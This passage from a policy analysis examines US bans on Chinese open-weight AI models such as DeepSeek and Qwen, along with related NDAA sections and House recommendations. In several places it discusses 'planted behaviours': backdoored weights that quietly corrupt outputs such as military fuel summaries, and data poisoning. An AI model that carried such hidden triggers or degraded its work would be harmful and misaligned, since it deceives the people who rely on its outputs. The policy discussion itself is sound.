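The rules address Qwen the least, though it is one of the most common starting points for derivative models. The Pentagon could use its list of Chinese military companies against Alibaba, Qwen's developer, but Alibaba has sued the department. After a federal court in California issued an order on 5 July 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) told its contracting officers to stop treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company on the basis of the list. The instruction concerns ordinary contracting rules and doesn't mention section 1532, but it shows how quickly a court can suspend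 the effects of a listing. Whether Alibaba meets the test of domicile is also open to argument, because it operates from Hangzhou but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

Guidance against Alibaba would also leave it unclear whether the restrictions applied to EdgeRunner, an American company that uploaded an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen in 2024. EdgeRunner could say that it had developed the product itself. The Secretary could settle this by stating that the guidance covers any model built from the named company's weights.

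Some companies are acting before the law requires them to. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX now owns Cursor and has its own models to offer instead.

Under any of these rules, a contractor has to know which models it is using. It can compare weights or read a configuration file, but often it will have to rely on the supplier's word. The Pentagon met a similar problem in March 2026, when it banned the American company Anthropic and gave contractors 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed a company from their entire supply chain, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond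 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). Anthropic sells mainly hosted access, which creates bills and account records that a free download often does not.

### The risks the rules name

The Homeland Security order is the only one of the three with published reasons, and most of them concern data. According to MeriTalk, the department cited DeepSeek's storage of user data in China, the transfer of prompts and answers to servers there, and security and privacy flaws found by forensic analysts. Some of the flaws were in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these concerns applies when the model's weights are run on an American server.

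Two of the department's warnings could apply to weights. It said that DeepSeek's models might produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, and that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Malware could come only in an unsafe file format or in code supplied with the model, and a careful user can avoid both. A planted behaviour might count as one of the "other security vulnerabilities", but the department's advice doesn't suggest it had one in mind. Until agencies have removed DeepSeek, the department wants them to watch network traffic, keep better logs and stop data from leaving. Better logs might help agencies find out what an agent had done, but traffic controls would do nothing about a false figure in a fuel summary.

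The department could have named planted behaviours. Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* describes FASC orders as meant to reduce the risk of "surveillance, denial, disruption, or manipulation" of technology and the information in it. The danger from the app is surveillance, while the fuel example involves something close to manipulation.

Section 1513 of the defence act addresses planted behaviours more directly than the bans do, and it doesn't single out China. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards that cover poisoned training data, adversarial tampering and insider threats, and to apply them to contractors. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of these standards against how much they would slow AI down, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favour speed. They cite a strategy memo from January 2026 in which Hegseth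 called on the department to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, on the grounds that moving too slowly was worse.

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to finish a common method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The model that one headquarters uses for fuel reports might never have that many users, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that a powerful system might not either.

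In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that deals with sabotage more directly. It requires military and intelligence contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026). A planted behaviour that spoils summaries would degrade the system. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The American supplier of a Qwen-based tool can promise that it has planted nothing itself, but it can't promise the same for Alibaba. In other respects, a downloaded model meets the memorandum's requirements better than a hosted American one, because its developer can't switch it off or change it.

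Neither of the main risks easily explains section 1532. Concern about data leaks gave Congress no reason to ban DeepSeek's weights on isolated servers, and concern about planted behaviours gave it little reason to treat DeepSeek differently from Alibaba or Moonshot, since the Chinese state could put pressure on any of them. The most likely explanation is political. Congress knew of DeepSeek because the company had alarmed Washington in January 2025, so it banned DeepSeek and left the Secretary to deal with the others.

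Even if the risk of planted behaviours is real, banning one developer's models does little to reduce it unless users move to a model with a lower risk. If the main model of each of six Chinese developers had a 2 per cent chance of containing a militarily useful planted behaviour, a unit that replaced DeepSeek with Qwen would still face a 2 per cent chance.

### What the House committees propose

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy and hard to track, and that price, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving their use. In their foreword, the chairmen compare the models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which federal agencies and police forces bought for years before Washington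 restricted new drone models in December 2025. They argue that AI models may be even harder to get rid of because renamed derivatives are hard to trace.

The committees come closest to the argument about planted behaviours in their fifth finding, where they warn that the "behavior and security properties" of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The warning fairly describes the limits of testing, but it concerns only what might be in the models. Uren, who likes other parts of the report, calls it "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks to companies. The committees received classified briefings, so they may know more than they can publish.

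The House Homeland Security Committee has firmer evidence about cyber attacks. In September, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This is a serious danger, but it comes from hackers who download the model, and a rule about what federal agencies may install won't stop them.

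The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cyber security grants from spending the money on these models. Mint reports that they also want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to the best American models for training. This would allow American companies to distil closed American models, which Chinese competitors are accused of doing without permission.

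The group of recommendations titled "Know What Is Running" is perhaps the most useful part of the plan. An agency that doesn't know which of its tools contain Qwen can't obey a ban on the model, or react quickly if someone found a planted behaviour in it.

Booz Allen has proposed that the government block Chinese models by default. Officials would then have to justify each use, whereas section 1532 requires the Secretary to justify each ban beyond DeepSeek. A default ban is a sensible response to a risk that tests can't rule out. But if exceptions required a test proving the model clean, nobody could supply one, and the ban would be permanent. It would work better to base exceptions on the task. For example, officials could allow a model that sorts public documents, has no access to other tools and has its work checked by people.

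### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has considered a broader ban. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Krishnamoorthi, 2025) would have required the supply-chain council to list, within 60 days, all AI produced or developed by a foreign adversary, and the government to publish the list within 180 days. Congress passed the narrower section 1532 instead.

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the obvious place for a new attempt, but it has moved slowly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate on 15 June. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, by 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA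 to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, so the two chambers had no agreed text. Both versions are older than the House committees' report, so its recommendations could be added only through later changes.

The House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. This could help against planted behaviours whatever happens to the bans. One unit that finds a wrong fuel figure will probably assume it is an ordinary mistake, but an office that receives similar reports from five units might notice that they all involve the same port.

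### Objections to a broad ban

The most common objection to the bans is cost, and it is stronger for companies than for armies. According to Kraus, the Pentagon already gives its staff American models, including ones from Google and xAI, through its own platform, GenAI.mil. An officer who wants help with a memo therefore loses little if Qwen is banned.

A force that needs weights for an isolated ship or vehicle has fewer choices. Obernolte told the hearing in April 2025 that an open-weight model from Google had reached 98 per cent of R1's performance at 3 per cent of the cost, so the gap then looked easy to close. By November 2026 the House committees had concluded that America lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. A force could still use an American open-weight model and accept somewhat worse results. The difference may not matter for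 summarising fuel reports, but it would matter more for cyber defence, where a lag of a few months counts.

Uren thinks the larger danger is that American labs fail to compete and the country comes to depend on cheaper Chinese models that are good enough. He would rather Washington build up American open-weight models than merely obstruct China's. The government could ban Chinese models and subsidize American ones at the same time, though, and a ban on federal use would give American developers a guaranteed customer.

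Researchers complain that the bans can hinder work on planted behaviours. Much of what is known about these behaviours comes from experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models, which are small enough to retrain with little compute and capable enough to be realistic test subjects. If the Secretary extended section 1532 to Alibaba, a laboratory running such experiments under a Pentagon contract would need a waiver, which the section allows for research but only case by case. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it presumably needs an exception to the Homeland Security order to keep testing DeepSeek's models. A standing exemption for testing on isolated machines would remove these obstacles at almost no risk.

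The most important objection is that a ban can make people feel safer than they are. A buyer who has confirmed that a model isn't Chinese may stop asking who fine-tuned it, what permissions it has, and whether anyone checks its output. A ban on Chinese developers wouldn't cover an altered copy of Llama that a criminal or an intelligence service had uploaded, and it would do nothing about agent hijacking.

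This is a reason not to rely on a ban, but only a weak reason not to have one. A foreign state has far better opportunities to plant a behaviour in a model made by its own companies than in one made elsewhere, so excluding such models from important military systems removes some risk. For an isolated command network, where American models are available and a failure could cost lives, a ban is probably worth the drawbacks. For a contractor's translation tool or a university laboratory, it probably isn't. Section 1532 applies the same rules in all of these cases. It bans DeepSeek and, unless further guidance is issued, allows Qwen.

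### China's rules for foreign models

China controls foreign AI by approving services, and has no public list of banned American developers. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the state's content rules. If the service could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. The regulator can have other agencies block a foreign service that doesn't comply. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China.

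A technical standard of February 2024 extended this approach to the models on which services are built. It required companies using another developer's foundation model to choose one already on file with the regulator, which ruled out a public chatbot based on an unregistered copy of Llama. The standard covers models derived from other models more clearly than the phrase "developed by" does in section 1532.

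The 2023 rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so ChatBIT's developers did not need approval under those rules to work with Llama. The PLA's requirements for its own classified networks are probably secret.

China's regulators mainly want to control what the public reads, and they test models for forbidden answers, not dormant triggers. But the Pentagon could borrow the idea of registering base models. Suppliers would have to declare which base model they used, and officials would decide where products built on it could run. The rule would cover a Qwen derivative under an American name, as long as the supplier knew its product's base model and declared it truthfully.
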